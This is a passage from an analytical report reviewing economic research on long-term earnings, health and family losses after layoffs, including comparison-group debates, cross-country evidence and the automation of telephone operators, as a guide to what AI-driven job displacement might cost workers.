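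Davis and von Wachter counted about 9 million layoffs a quarter in 2011 and wrote that "many, perhaps most, of these job loss events involve little financial loss", so they would not apply these numbers to job loss in general. The displacement rate in their data was roughly 20 to 25 percent as large as the annual rate of job destruction, which measures jobs lost at shrinking and closing workplaces. The two rates cover different groups of workers, so the ratio is not the share of destroyed jobs held by long-tenured men, but it suggests that costly displacement is a substantial minority of job loss even in a healthy economy. Displacement also rises sharply in recessions, and its rate went from 1.9 percent in 1980 to 5 percent in 1983.

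### Whether the comparison group exaggerates the loss

The most serious objection to the Pennsylvania estimate is that it compares laid-off workers with workers who stayed with one employer throughout. Nobody knew in 1980 which workers would keep their jobs until 1986, so choosing them afterwards produces a comparison group with unusually good luck.

*Choosing a Control Group for Displaced Workers* (Krolikowski 2017) uses a simple model to show that comparing displaced workers with people who never lose a job can make a temporary loss look permanent. Suppose every worker earns $50,000 a year but has a 15 percent chance each year of losing the job and going without pay for that year. Workers who lose a job return to full pay the next year unless they lose a job again, so the true effect of a job loss lasts one year. In later years, these workers still face the ordinary 15 percent risk, so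 they earn $42,500 on average. The comparison group, chosen because its members never lost a job, earns $50,000. An event study using that group would find a permanent loss of 15 percent.

Krolikowski instead compares people who lose a job in a given year with people who do not, regardless of what happens to either group later. Using a long-running survey of American families, he found an earnings loss of about 25 percent ten years after displacement with the standard comparison, much as in Pennsylvania, but under 5 percent with his own.

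That figure is probably too low, because losing one job can make a worker more likely to lose the next. In the survey, the yearly risk of displacement averaged 4.5 percent but was above 10 percent in the couple of years after a first displacement. The alternative method leaves out later job losses that result from the first, though they are part of its cost. Krolikowski calculates that the ten-year loss would be about 9 percent if the first displacement caused all of the extra risk. He therefore expects the true figure to lie between the two estimates.

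Krolikowski's comparison is the better one for judging AI layoffs, since workers who keep their jobs now still face the normal risk of losing them later. It casts serious doubt on the 25 percent figure but much less on Davis and von Wachter's results, because their comparison group only had to stay with the same employer through the year of displacement and the two years after it. When Krolikowski applied their method to his survey data, the results were close to those from his own method.

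Davis and von Wachter's comparison group excludes people who quit or lost jobs in smaller layoffs during those three years. Including them reduces the estimated losses by about a quarter, which would lower 1.4 years of earnings to about 1.1 and 2.8 to 2.1. Davis and von Wachter think the larger figures are more accurate. They cite a check that produced very similar estimates by comparing everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with everyone at other firms. This method doesn't require deciding which departures were voluntary, and it also addresses the concern that employers dismiss the workers whose pay would have stagnated anyway.

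*The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* (Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining, 2022) used German data to pair each man who lost a long-held job in a mass layoff with a similar man who kept his that year but might quit or lose it later. Ten years after the layoff, the displaced men still earned about 15 percent less than the men they were paired with. That figure counts displaced men who had become self-employed or moved abroad as earning nothing. Among those who still appeared in the records, daily wages were about 6 percent lower and days worked about 3 percent lower, which implies an earnings loss of 9 or 10 percent.

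A long-run earnings loss of about a tenth therefore seems well supported for long-tenured workers who lose their jobs in mass layoffs, with larger losses in a recession. Krolikowski's range may be lower partly because his sample includes workers who were fired and is not limited to people who had held their jobs for a long time or lost them in large layoffs.

These estimates also give a rough figure for AI. If 45 percent of the 1.5 million workers a year in Goldman Sachs's newer forecast are long-tenured, as in the latest displacement survey, that is 675,000 people. If each earned average pay and lost 1.4 years of it, each year's group would lose the equivalent of about 0.6 percent of the country's annual pay, spread over two decades. The economy could absorb that easily, but it would be one of the largest financial losses of these workers' lives.

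### Why pay stays lower

If a worker's pay depended only on skills that every employer valued equally, a laid-off worker would lose little more than the time spent looking for work. In the standard models economists use to study unemployment, losing a job has only minor consequences. Davis and von Wachter tested several of these models and found that even the one with the largest losses produced less than a quarter of the earnings losses they measured.

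One possible cause of lower earnings after a layoff is the loss of an employer's pay premium. Some employers pay more than others for the same worker, perhaps because they are more profitable or have a union. Economists estimate these premiums from the pay of people who change jobs. If workers who move from firm A to firm B typically take a 10 percent pay cut, and those who move from B to A gain 10 percent, A's premium is about 10 percent higher than B's. Someone who loses a job at A and finds one at B therefore earns less, even with the same skills.

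Workers may also lose the value of skills that suit one firm or occupation. A machinist who knows how to keep one plant's aging equipment running has knowledge that no other employer needs. Some workers lose a job that fit them unusually well and are unlikely to find another that fits as well.

A third explanation is that displaced workers fall down the job ladder. People usually reach good jobs over several years, through a series of moves to somewhat better employers. After a layoff they start again lower down, where jobs tend to be less secure, so a second layoff can undo their progress. This overlaps with the loss of employer premiums, since the firms that pay them are often higher on the ladder.

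The Pennsylvania results fit more than one explanation for the earnings losses. In the fifth year after being laid off, manufacturing workers who left the sector were still earning 38 percent less, while those who found new manufacturing jobs were earning 17 to 19 percent less. The gap suggests that workers who left lost the value of their manufacturing skills or wage premiums common in the sector, though those who stayed may have been more employable to begin with. Even workers who found jobs in the same narrow industry lost 17 percent, so part of the loss must have been tied to their former employer.

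Two studies have directly measured the role of employer premiums and reached very different results. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2018) studied workers in Washington State who lost jobs they had held for at least six years in mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Unusually, the state's records include hours as well as earnings. Five years later, these workers earned 16 percent less than a comparison group that had stayed with one employer. Lower hourly wages accounted for 55 percent of the loss and shorter hours for the rest. Lost employer premiums explained only a quarter of the fall in hourly wages and 11 percent of the fall in earnings. Lachowska and colleagues concluded that the workers had mainly lost specific skills or a good match with their employer. In Germany, Schmieder and colleagues found that lost premiums explained most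 of the fall in wages.

Part of the disagreement comes from where the displaced workers had been employed. Workers leaving employers with high wage premiums tend to move to lower-premium ones, while some workers leaving low-premium employers move to higher-premium ones, so gains and losses can partly cancel out, as they did in Washington. The German workers came mostly from high-premium employers and had much more to lose. Those from the top fifth of employers in the German sample lost over 10 percent of their wages through lower premiums alone.

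This explains only part of the gap, as Schmieder and colleagues acknowledge. German workers from the lowest-premium employers had no lasting loss of wages, whereas in Washington wages fell substantially whatever kind of employer people had left. Timing is not an obvious explanation either, because the Washington layoffs took place during and just after a deep recession, and in Germany recessions made the loss of premiums larger. Skills specific to one employer may matter more in the United States, but neither study can establish that.

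What could help workers displaced by AI depends on why their earnings fell. Retraining can replace a lost skill, but it won't restore the pay premium from a former employer unless it leads to a job at a better-paying firm. If AI reduces the value of a skill everywhere, workers could suffer that loss on top of the losses that follow any mass layoff.

The Pennsylvania results are more encouraging for office workers, with a fifth-year loss of only 3.5 percent in finance, insurance and real estate. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that skills in these industries were easier to transfer, or that rapid employment growth made similar jobs easier to find. That growth would no longer protect workers if AI reduced employment across the industry, and the estimate is based on only 183 workers. In Washington, average losses were large even though 41 percent of the displaced workers came from a group of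 industries that includes finance, information, professional services and administrative support.

### Differences between countries

*The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the same research design to employment records from seven European countries. Displaced workers in Denmark and Sweden had the smallest earnings losses. Losses were three times as large in Italy, Spain and Portugal, and in between in France and Austria. The main reason for the difference was that displaced workers in southern Europe were less likely to find another job. Lost employer premiums explained a substantial part of the fall in wages in all seven countries, which is closer to the German result than to Washington's.

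The size of the damage is therefore not fixed, and policy may be able to reduce it. *Active labour market policies reduce earnings declines following job loss*, from VATT, the Finnish research institute where one of the researchers works, credits help with job search and training for the smaller losses. That is plausible, but Denmark and Sweden differ from Italy and Portugal in many other ways, and seven countries are too few to isolate the effect of one policy.

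Schmieder and colleagues calculated that German unemployment insurance replaced only about 25 percent of displaced workers' lost earnings. Benefits cover time without a job, but much of the long-term loss comes from lower pay after workers return to a job.

A strong welfare state also cannot fully protect workers from a general slump. In the early 1990s, Finland had one of the worst recessions in its modern history. *Economic crises and unemployment persistence* (Verho, 2017) found that over 90 percent of the workers studied became unemployed after their plants closed, and that their employment initially fell by more than 58 percent compared with that of similar workers who had kept their jobs. If AI displaced many people during a recession, their prospects might depend more on the recession than on any program for displaced workers.

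### Health and children

The harm extends beyond earnings. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the Pennsylvania employment records to nationwide Social Security death records from 1980 to 2006. According to Davis and von Wachter's summary, death rates among men who had lost stable jobs rose by up to 100 percent in the years soon after the layoff. For middle-aged men, whose risk of death is low, that could mean a rise from three deaths per thousand a year to six, for example. The increase shrank over time but lasted for the full 20 years of the study. If it continued for the rest of their lives, the men would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average.

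Poor health could have caused some of the job losses, but that is less likely when an employer cuts its workforce by 30 percent or more. A bigger limitation is that Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was, as Davis and von Wachter put it, "a very bad case scenario", and they expect smaller effects in most other times and places. Still, they cite studies that found higher death rates after displacement in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance, so losing medical coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

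The evidence on children is more limited. Davis and von Wachter cite research finding that children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and other work suggesting that sons earned less as adults if their fathers' earnings had fallen permanently.

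## Why some displaced workers recover and others do not

The earnings losses reported after mass layoffs are averages, and few workers lose the average amount. Some soon earn as much as before, while others lose several years' pay. The time a worker spends without a job predicts the later loss well, after both ordinary separations and mass layoffs. Traits such as age and education identify groups that lose more on average, but they are much less useful for predicting what will happen to a particular person.

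### Time out of work and later earnings

*Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) uses linked records of workers and employers from California, North Carolina, Oregon, Washington and Wisconsin. It covers workers aged 25 to 55 who had held their jobs for at least three years, and counts them as displaced if they left a firm that shrank by 30 percent or more in about a year. The researchers used national records to follow people who moved to other states.

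Workers displaced in the second quarter of 2005 at first earned $4,070 a quarter less than they otherwise would have, and six years later they were still about $1,000 a quarter behind. Among those who found a new employer within two years, people who started the new job in the same calendar quarter they lost the old one had no lasting loss on average. Those who started in the next quarter were still losing more than $1,000 a quarter six years later, and those who had been jobless for at least four full quarters were losing more than $3,000.

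The table shows how common each length of joblessness was and the average loss over the 20 quarters after workers found a new job. The loss column excludes people who had worked for temporary-help agencies.

| Start of the new job | Share of job changers, 2005 | Share of job changers, 2009 | Average earnings loss, 2005 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quarter | 50% | 31% | 2% |
| Next quarter | 25% | 23% | 12% |
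| After one full quarter without work | 9% | 11% | 22% |
| After two | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| After three | 3% | 7% | 28% |
| After four or more | 7% | 21% | 35% |

People who lost jobs in 2009, during a severe recession, had losses similar to those of people who lost jobs in 2005 and were out of work for the same length of time. But three times as many of the 2009 group were out of work for a year or more. Combining the 2005 loss for each length of joblessness with the 2009 share of workers at each length raises the average loss from about 11 percent to about 17 percent. Longer joblessness may therefore explain much of why Davis and von Wachter found larger losses when unemployment was high.

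These groups are crude. Someone who loses a job on January 2 and starts another on March 28 is in the same-quarter group despite nearly three months without work, while someone who changes jobs over the last weekend of March may be in the next-quarter group. Some of the quick movers had probably quit for better jobs. The estimates also exclude people who still had no job after two years and who probably fared worst. They made up 9 percent of those leaving shrinking firms in 2005 and 15 percent in 2009.

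### Ordinary separations can do as much damage

Fallick and colleagues also followed people who left firms that were not shrinking sharply. These people lost about as much in earnings as displaced workers who had been jobless for the same time, so once time out of work was taken into account, the health of the old firm barely helped predict later earnings. In 2005, the two groups also took about equally long to find new employers.

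Of every 100 workers who left sharply shrinking firms in 2005, about 60 had a new employer by the end of the next quarter. This partly supports the view that AI layoffs will do little harm. If other firms hire people displaced by AI that quickly, many of those people will lose little or nothing, however large the layoffs are.

But the finding also suggests that ordinary churn can be harmful. A claims processor who leaves a healthy insurer and then spends a year without work can expect to lose about as much as one dismissed in a mass layoff. If AI makes employers slower to hire, it could make job losses that have nothing to do with AI more damaging, and so do lasting harm to experienced workers as well as to people looking for a first job.

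The result conflicts with the older Pennsylvania study, in which people who left healthier employers recovered within three to five years. Fallick and colleagues changed how they treated job tenure, plant closures, workers recalled by their old employer and people who moved out of state, but none of these changes explained the difference. The Pennsylvania study also excluded anyone who went a full calendar year without earnings, which would have removed many of the people who were out of work longest. Fallick and colleagues did not test that restriction but doubt that it matters enough to explain the gap. The disagreement remains unresolved, though the newer study probably deserves more weight because it covers more places and a wider range of economic conditions.

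Workers who find new jobs quickly can still lose earnings. Rose and Shem-Tov found that people who lose low-wage jobs earn less in the long run mainly because they work less. Workers who had earned $15 to $30 an hour had comparable long-run losses, but mostly because their hourly pay fell.

### Whether joblessness itself causes the loss

Joblessness and lower earnings could be linked without one causing the other. *The Collapse of Human Capital Ladders in Recessions* (2026) points out that less skilled workers tend to stay unemployed longer and to work at lower-quality firms. If employers hire the most capable laid-off workers first, those still unemployed a year later will earn less once hired, even if the wait itself did not reduce their earnings.

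Fallick and colleagues tested several such explanations. One was that some people may care less about steady work, so they return slowly and accept shorter hours. But the pattern was just as strong among men aged 35 to 44, most of whom are firmly attached to work. These men lost 3 percent if they found a job in the same quarter and 34 percent if they were jobless for four quarters or more. The researchers also looked at 8,400 displaced workers who had changed jobs before. If some people were habitually slow to return to work, those who took a long time before should have done so again, but the correlation between the two gaps was only 0.01.

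Other researchers give lasting differences between workers a larger role. Gregory, Menzio and Wiczer, in *The Alpha Beta Gamma of the Labor Market*, sorted American workers into three types by their employment histories. More than half belong to a type that usually finds a new job within three months. Fewer than a fifth belong to a type that often stays jobless for over a year. But workers in this group seldom keep a job for more than two years, so few of them would appear in a study of workers with at least three years' tenure. Lasting differences between workers may therefore explain more of the long-term joblessness in ordinary churn than among long-tenured displaced workers.

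Weak local demand could also cause both long joblessness and low pay. Yet after a long spell without work, workers lost 33 percent of their pay where their industry was growing strongly in their state, compared with 27 percent where it was weak. The pattern also held among people leaving the same firm. This evidence helps, but it is limited because a state is a poor measure of a local labor market, and someone in Fresno cannot easily take a job in San Francisco.

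A third possibility is that people lose skills while out of work. Fallick and colleagues doubt this because earnings losses are so much larger for workers who find a job in the next quarter than for those who find one in the same quarter, and because the losses last for years after people return to work. Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2023), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, tested it with a German survey that measured newly unemployed people's arithmetic, verbal fluency and memory up to four times over three years. The long-term unemployed earned about 20 percent less on their return than people who had found work quickly, and depression and loneliness rose, but none of these abilities declined. The estimates rule out a loss of skill large enough to reduce pay by more than about 1 percent after a year.

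General tests, though, cannot show whether a programmer has fallen behind on current tools. Cohen and colleagues cite two studies that did find skill losses among people who were unemployed early in their careers. Those findings matter here if AI mainly affects young workers.

The type of employer people end up with explains a good deal more. In the five-state data, workers who had been jobless for at least four quarters moved to firms that paid comparable workers about 14 percent less, which accounted for 69 percent of the fall in their pay. Lachowska and colleagues, however, attribute only 17 percent of displaced workers' losses to lower-paying employers in a later version of their Washington study. It is also unclear why a longer wait leads to a lower-paying employer. People may lower their standards as their savings run out, or employers may take a long gap as a bad sign.

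Some of the damage seems to come from joblessness itself. Schmieder, von Wachter and Bender used differences in how long people could receive unemployment benefits, which affect how long they stay out of work for reasons unrelated to their ability. They estimated that each additional month without a job lowers later wages by 0.8 percent, enough to explain about a third of the average wage drop after unemployment. At that rate, a full year without a job would lower wages by nearly 10 percent, a serious loss but far smaller than the earnings gap between people who return to work quickly and those who take a year.

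When AI displaces workers, the most important reason some do not recover may be a general fall in demand for their skills. Fallick and colleagues had no evidence to test this explanation. Finding a new job faster would not restore pay lost because of such a fall.

### Catastrophic losses behind a moderate average

Suppose ten people who each earn $50,000 lose their jobs when a factory closes, and their average loss over the next five years is $25,000. Each might have lost $25,000, or nine might have found equally good jobs immediately while the tenth never worked again and lost $250,000. An event study that estimates average losses would give the same result in both cases.

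Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusters and Casualties*, estimated a separate loss for each of 15,500 workers whose firms closed in West Germany between 2000 and 2005. All had been with a firm of at least 50 employees for two years or more. For each of them, the researchers looked for people who had kept their jobs and had the same sex, education, occupation and broad industry. They chose the 20 whose past earnings were most similar and combined them into a "synthetic" worker whose earnings before the closure closely matched those of the displaced one. The loss of worker i in year t is

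Lossᵢₜ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼYⱼₜ − Yᵢₜ

Here Yᵢₜ is what the displaced worker earned, Yⱼₜ is what comparison worker j earned, and the weights wᵢⱼ are zero or more and add up to 1. If a machinist used to earn €40,000, the best match might give equal weight to one colleague on €36,000 and another on €44,000. If those two later earn €38,000 and €46,000, the machinist would probably have earned €42,000 without being displaced. If the machinist actually earned €30,000, the loss that year would be €12,000.

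One heating and air-conditioning firm that closed in 2000 shows how much results can vary among similar workers. Of its 30 workers in the study, 29 had completed an apprenticeship and 20 did the same kind of technical job. The group's average loss peaked in the third year at about €18,000, or 38 percent of previous earnings. About a third suffered sharp losses straight away, but many others earned as much as their synthetic counterparts or more.

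Across all the closures, workers lost an average of 1.26 years' pay over five years, but the most common loss was about three months' pay (0.28 years). Nearly a quarter earned more than their synthetic counterparts. The worst-affected quarter lost an average of 3.6 years' pay out of a possible five or so, and their losses equaled about 70 percent of the whole group's net loss.

Hanushek and colleagues' conclusion that most workers recover quickly is stronger than their figures support. When they divided workers into tenths by total loss, the six worst-affected tenths did not, on average, return to their expected earnings within five years. The group averages also imply that the middle half of workers lost about a year's pay each. The German closures therefore fall between the two versions of the ten-worker example, since a few workers had ruinous losses, many had substantial ones, and a sizable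 group lost little or nothing.

The largest losses and gains should both be read with some caution. The researchers recorded zero earnings for people who retired, became self-employed or took certain government jobs, so some of the largest recorded losses were not catastrophes. People who keep their jobs also do better or worse than expected. When the researchers repeated the analysis on workers whose firms had stayed open, they found gains of similar size, so many of the displaced workers who came out ahead may have done so for reasons unrelated to the closure.

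### How well traits predict who will be hurt

In the German data, workers with no vocational qualification lost an average of 1.9 years' pay, those with an apprenticeship 1.2 years and university graduates 0.8. Women lost more than men, and workers over 45 lost more than those under 30. But age, sex, education, citizenship, occupation, region and the closing firm together explained only about 17 percent of the variation in individual losses. The closing firm accounted for most of that, and education accounted for 0.1 percent after controlling for the other traits.

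Groups can differ clearly on average even when their members' results overlap almost completely. Hanushek and colleagues found 855 pairs of workers from the same firm, with the same occupation, sex and age group, with one in the worst-affected quarter and the other in the best-off quarter. The more successful workers usually moved to a new firm at once, often in another industry, and stayed there. The others started new jobs later and kept changing them. This difference is partly a result of how the workers were grouped, since a year without earnings makes anyone much more likely to fall in the worst-affected quarter. Still, the pairs show that similar people can have very different luck or make very different choices after the same closure.

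The German results are weak evidence about workers with university degrees, because only 2 percent of the sample, or about 300 people, had one.

Evidence from Sweden suggests that it may be possible to predict which displaced workers will lose the most. In *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, Athey, Simon and colleagues (2023) studied about 180,000 workers displaced by 21,000 closures between 1997 and 2014. They used a machine-learning method that repeatedly splits workers into groups with different average losses, based on dozens of facts about each worker, workplace, industry and region. They then tested its predictions on closures left out of the training data. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46 percent of their earnings in the year after displacement, while the tenth with the smallest predicted losses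 lost 6 percent. Over seven years, the first group lost about two years' pay and the second about four months' pay.

Age and schooling mattered a great deal in Sweden. Young graduates lost less than 10 percent, while older workers who had not finished high school lost more than 40 percent. But within nearly every combination of age and schooling, the method identified a quarter of workers who did clearly better than the overall average and a quarter who did clearly worse. The worst-affected quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-affected quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling. Location and industry explained much of the difference. Poor local conditions hurt already vulnerable workers most, while those with the best prospects did fairly well everywhere.

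The two studies can be reconciled because the Swedish method identifies groups with high average losses, and each group still includes people who lose almost nothing. Hanushek and colleagues tried a similar method on their German data. In the first year, earnings fell by 47 percent for the tenth of workers it predicted would do worst, compared with 83 percent for the tenth with the largest losses according to the researchers' estimates for each worker.

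### Aiming help and forecasting harm

Programs aimed at particular kinds of workers can do much better than chance at reaching those who need help most, but they may still miss many of them, as Hanushek and colleagues warn in *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (2025), a summary of the German study. Athey and colleagues compared simple rules for choosing whom to help. Workers chosen at random lost 22 percent of their earnings, while the oldest 5 percent lost 43 percent and the 5 percent that the full model ranked as most vulnerable lost 50 percent. The best simple rule prioritized everyone over 59, along with people aged 51 to 58 in highly routine work.

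That rule may not apply to AI because it comes from closures that fell heavily on manufacturing, while the workers most exposed to AI include many educated people in city offices. Scores of adaptive capacity also combine workers' traits and have the same limits when applied to individuals.

A program could also target help by time out of work, which requires no forecast. If it began after the first full quarter without a job, it would have skipped about 60 of every 100 people who left shrinking firms in 2005 and concentrated on those with the largest expected losses. But waiting would hurt workers if joblessness itself does damage, and the program would miss people who quickly accept a much worse job. Payments based on the earnings a worker has lost would reach both groups. Spreading the same money evenly works badly when losses are very unequal. In the ten-worker example where one worker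 bears all the losses, paying everyone $25,000 would give $225,000 to the nine workers who had lost nothing and leave the tenth $225,000 short.

Forecasts based on age or education can also hide large differences between workers in the same group. The model in *Too Fast to Adjust* assumes that displaced workers who find new jobs keep about 95 percent of their earlier earnings if they are young, 92 percent in mid-career and 74 percent if they are older. These are geometric averages from survey data. A figure of 74 percent could mean that every older worker took a 26 percent pay cut, or that half returned to full pay and the other half lost 45 percent. The forecast of total lost earnings may be similar in both cases, but the number of people with severe, lasting losses would be different.

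Workers displaced by AI may well lose less on average because they are better educated, but a smaller average loss can still leave many people badly hurt. If AI displaced a million graduates and only one in ten had a catastrophic loss, that would be 100,000 people.

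## Workers whose occupations were automated in the past

People who lose a job in an occupation that technology is shrinking do worse than other people who lose jobs. But many workers in such occupations are never dismissed. They retire, change careers or stay on while employers hire fewer replacements, and on average they lose much less than victims of mass layoffs. The harm from past automation depended heavily on how fast the occupation shrank and whether other employers were hiring.

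### Whether technology makes a job loss costlier

In April 2026, the Goldman Sachs economists Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels published a study of Americans who had lost jobs in occupations disrupted by technology. They used government surveys that followed more than 20,000 people for decades, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*). They identified the occupations that technology had shrunk most in each decade since 1980, and compared people who lost jobs in them with people who lost other jobs.

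Workers displaced by technology took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and their pay fell by over 3 percent more when they started their new jobs. Over the ten years after the job loss, their inflation-adjusted earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of workers who had never been displaced, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. For example, if a worker who kept a $50,000 job was earning $60,000 a decade later, a similar worker displaced by technology would be earning about $55,000, and one displaced for other reasons about $57,500.

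The 5-point gap is the better measure of what technology adds because it compares two groups of people who lost jobs. Krolikowski's work on comparison groups suggests that the 10-point gap is too large, because people who never lose a job are unusually lucky. The 5-point gap could still reflect differences in age or schooling if the economists did not fully adjust for them. Goldman Sachs is a bank rather than a research institute, and its study is known mainly through press reports that describe the method only briefly.

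Workers can count as displaced by technology under this classification even if no machine took their jobs. A typist whose employer went bankrupt in 1992 would presumably count. This is useful for judging AI because it tests whether losing a job is worse when other employers also want fewer people with the same skills. Mei and Rindels found that displaced workers often moved into more routine jobs that required less analysis and less dealing with people.

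Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much in cumulative earnings as other workers. Wallace reports in *Losing your job to AI doesn’t just lead to unemployment* that workers with shorter tenure also did better. But even people displaced between the ages of 25 and 35 built up less wealth, largely because they bought homes later, and were less likely to be married at any given age.

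Workers who took vocational or technical training within three years saw their wages grow about 2 percentage points more over the decade, and they were 10 percentage points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of these differences may exist because more motivated people sign up for training. Even if training caused all of the extra wage growth, 2 points is small compared with a 10-point shortfall in wage growth.

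### How new skill requirements make ordinary layoffs worse

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, studied how technology can hurt displaced workers even when it did not cause them to lose their jobs. They used the skills listed in nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to measure how quickly each occupation's requirements were changing. They concluded that technological change accounts for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss.

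Suppose a bookkeeper has used the same software for 15 years when her employer closes. Other firms still hire bookkeepers, but their new positions require systems she has never used. She takes a job as a payroll clerk, which uses her existing skills but pays less. If her employer had stayed open, she might have kept her old salary for years. Braxton and Taska found that their results came from workers leaving the occupations most exposed to technological change, which fits this account.

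The 45 percent figure is not the share of job losses that technology causes. It also overlaps with other explanations for lower earnings, such as losing an employer that paid more than others for similar workers, because people who change occupation usually change employer too. Job advertisements list what employers ask for, which may be more than the job needs when there are many applicants.

If the finding is right, it seriously weakens the comparison between AI layoffs and normal churn. In that comparison, the roughly 1.6 million ordinary layoffs each month are a fixed baseline, but AI could make many of them more harmful to workers by changing what employers require of new hires. Nobody would attribute those layoffs to AI, so no count of AI job cuts would include the harm.

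### The mechanization of telephone operation

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Operators connected callers by plugging wires into jacks on a switchboard. As networks grew, the number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of subscribers, so telephone companies needed ever more operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer, and about half its workers were operators.

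Mechanical switching let callers connect themselves by turning a dial. Preparing a telephone exchange for it took two or three years, but the final changeover from operators to machines, called a cutover, took a few minutes. AT&T's engineers began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917 and expected it to eliminate up to 80 percent of operators there. By 1940, 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dial service, and the last ones got it in 1978.

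Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used the uneven timing to measure what happened to workers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, had its cutover in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, had to wait until March 1939. For just over 14 years, Lowell gives some idea of what would have happened in Lawrence without the machines. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities with populations up to 100,000, where the whole city usually changed over at once; 261 of them had done so by 1940. Larger cities tended to go first, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. They found no sign that employment was already changing differently in cities that were about to automate.

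After a city switched from manual to mechanical telephone switching, the number of young women working as telephone operators there immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent. About 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women in the city permanently disappeared.

#### The women who already had the job

These women were hard to follow over time because most changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross solved this with family trees that amateur genealogists had linked to census records. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

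Most operators would have left the job anyway. Without a cutover, only about a quarter were still operators ten years later, and a cutover reduced that share by 8 percentage points. Women over 25, who were more likely to have made a career of the job, suffered most. A cutover made them about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. Among women of all ages who still worked, those from cities with a cutover were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 percent less.

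These figures probably understate the harm. The census recorded no wages before 1940, so the researchers had to use the typical pay of each occupation, which misses pay cuts within an occupation. A woman who spent three years out of work and then found a similar job would show no loss. Feigenbaum and Gross cite a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, which found 51 reemployed after a year. Many had been unemployed in the meantime and returned to lower wages.

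The operators also show how comparing job losses to churn can mislead. Up to 40 percent of them left each year, so a company with 100 operators might hire 40 replacements annually. Dismissing 80 would equal two years of normal turnover, and on that basis someone in 1924 could have called the cutover unimportant. That would have been roughly right for an 18-year-old who planned to stay for two years, but badly wrong for a 35-year-old senior operator.

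#### The women who came later

Young women who reached working age after a cutover were just as likely to have jobs as those in cities without one. The estimated effect on their employment rate is almost exactly zero, but the estimate is not very precise. A fall as large as the loss of operator jobs is unlikely but possible.

Many of these women became secretaries and typists, whose pay was similar, or waitresses, whose pay was lower. Those in their early twenties were more likely to get the office jobs, while teenagers more often went into restaurants. Overall, young women's occupations paid about 1 percent less than they would have without the cutover. For those aged 16 to 20, the difference was about 2 percent.

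Feigenbaum and Gross considered several possible reasons why employment held up. They found no clear fall in wages, although the data cannot exclude a change of up to 10 percent. A fall could have made employers willing to hire everyone. The women did not seem to push other groups out of these occupations. The dial system also did not make the rest of the economy much more productive. It saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone companies usually raised their prices after installing it.

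They favor the explanation that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. Most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor who had been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff might now hire a stenographer to take notes. This would be an example of Acemoglu and Restrepo's reinstatement effect. The case for this explanation rests partly on ruling out others, but the growth in industries that had not employed secretaries before gives it some direct support.

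The adjustment did not work everywhere. In cities where the early years of the Great Depression were most severe, young women's employment fell after cutovers. Manufacturing cities also absorbed them less well, probably because factories mostly hired men. New work appeared where employers were expanding and willing to hire these women. Employers were selective about which women they hired, and AT&T itself employed no Black operators until after 1940.

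### Why gradual decline costs less

An occupation can shrink without dismissals if it shrinks more slowly than people leave it. Suppose an industry employs 1,000 claims processors, and each year 30 retire and 70 move to other work. If AI reduces the number needed by 50 in a year, employers can hire 50 people instead of the usual 100 and dismiss nobody. If AI reduces the number needed by 300 in a year, employers have to dismiss 200 people even if they hire nobody.

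People who find the churn comparison reassuring are right that turnover protects workers, but only turnover within the shrinking occupation helps. This protection weakens when jobs are scarce, because workers stay in their jobs.

Swedish records show that workers lose less when an occupation declines slowly. *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022) identified occupations whose US employment had fallen by at least a quarter since the mid-1980s, and checked whether technology was a likely cause. It then compared Swedes who worked in those occupations in 1985 with Swedes of similar age, education, income and location whose occupations had not declined as much, following both groups until 2013.

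The average loss was 2 to 5 percent of total earnings over the 28 years. For comparison, Athey and colleagues found that Swedes who lost their jobs when workplaces closed earned 24 percent less than similar workers a year later and 8 percent less after ten years. Edin and colleagues attribute the smaller losses to how slowly the occupations declined, over years or even decades. Older workers could retire, fewer young people entered, and others had time to change occupations. Sweden also spends heavily on retraining, but Edin and colleagues found similarly modest losses in the United States, though those estimates are less precise.

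The two Swedish studies averaged over different groups. Athey and colleagues included only people who had lost a job, whereas Edin and colleagues included everyone who had started in a declining occupation, even those who stayed in it until they retired. If ten workers in a hundred lost 30 percent of their career earnings and the other ninety lost nothing, the average loss would be 3 percent. The small average that Edin and colleagues found is therefore compatible with Goldman's finding of large losses among displaced workers.

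Losing 5 percent of earnings over 28 years amounts to about 1.4 years of pay. Workers who were in the lowest-paid third of their occupation in 1985 lost 8 to 11 percent, or two to three years of pay. Many victims of mass layoffs lose as much, but over a shorter period.

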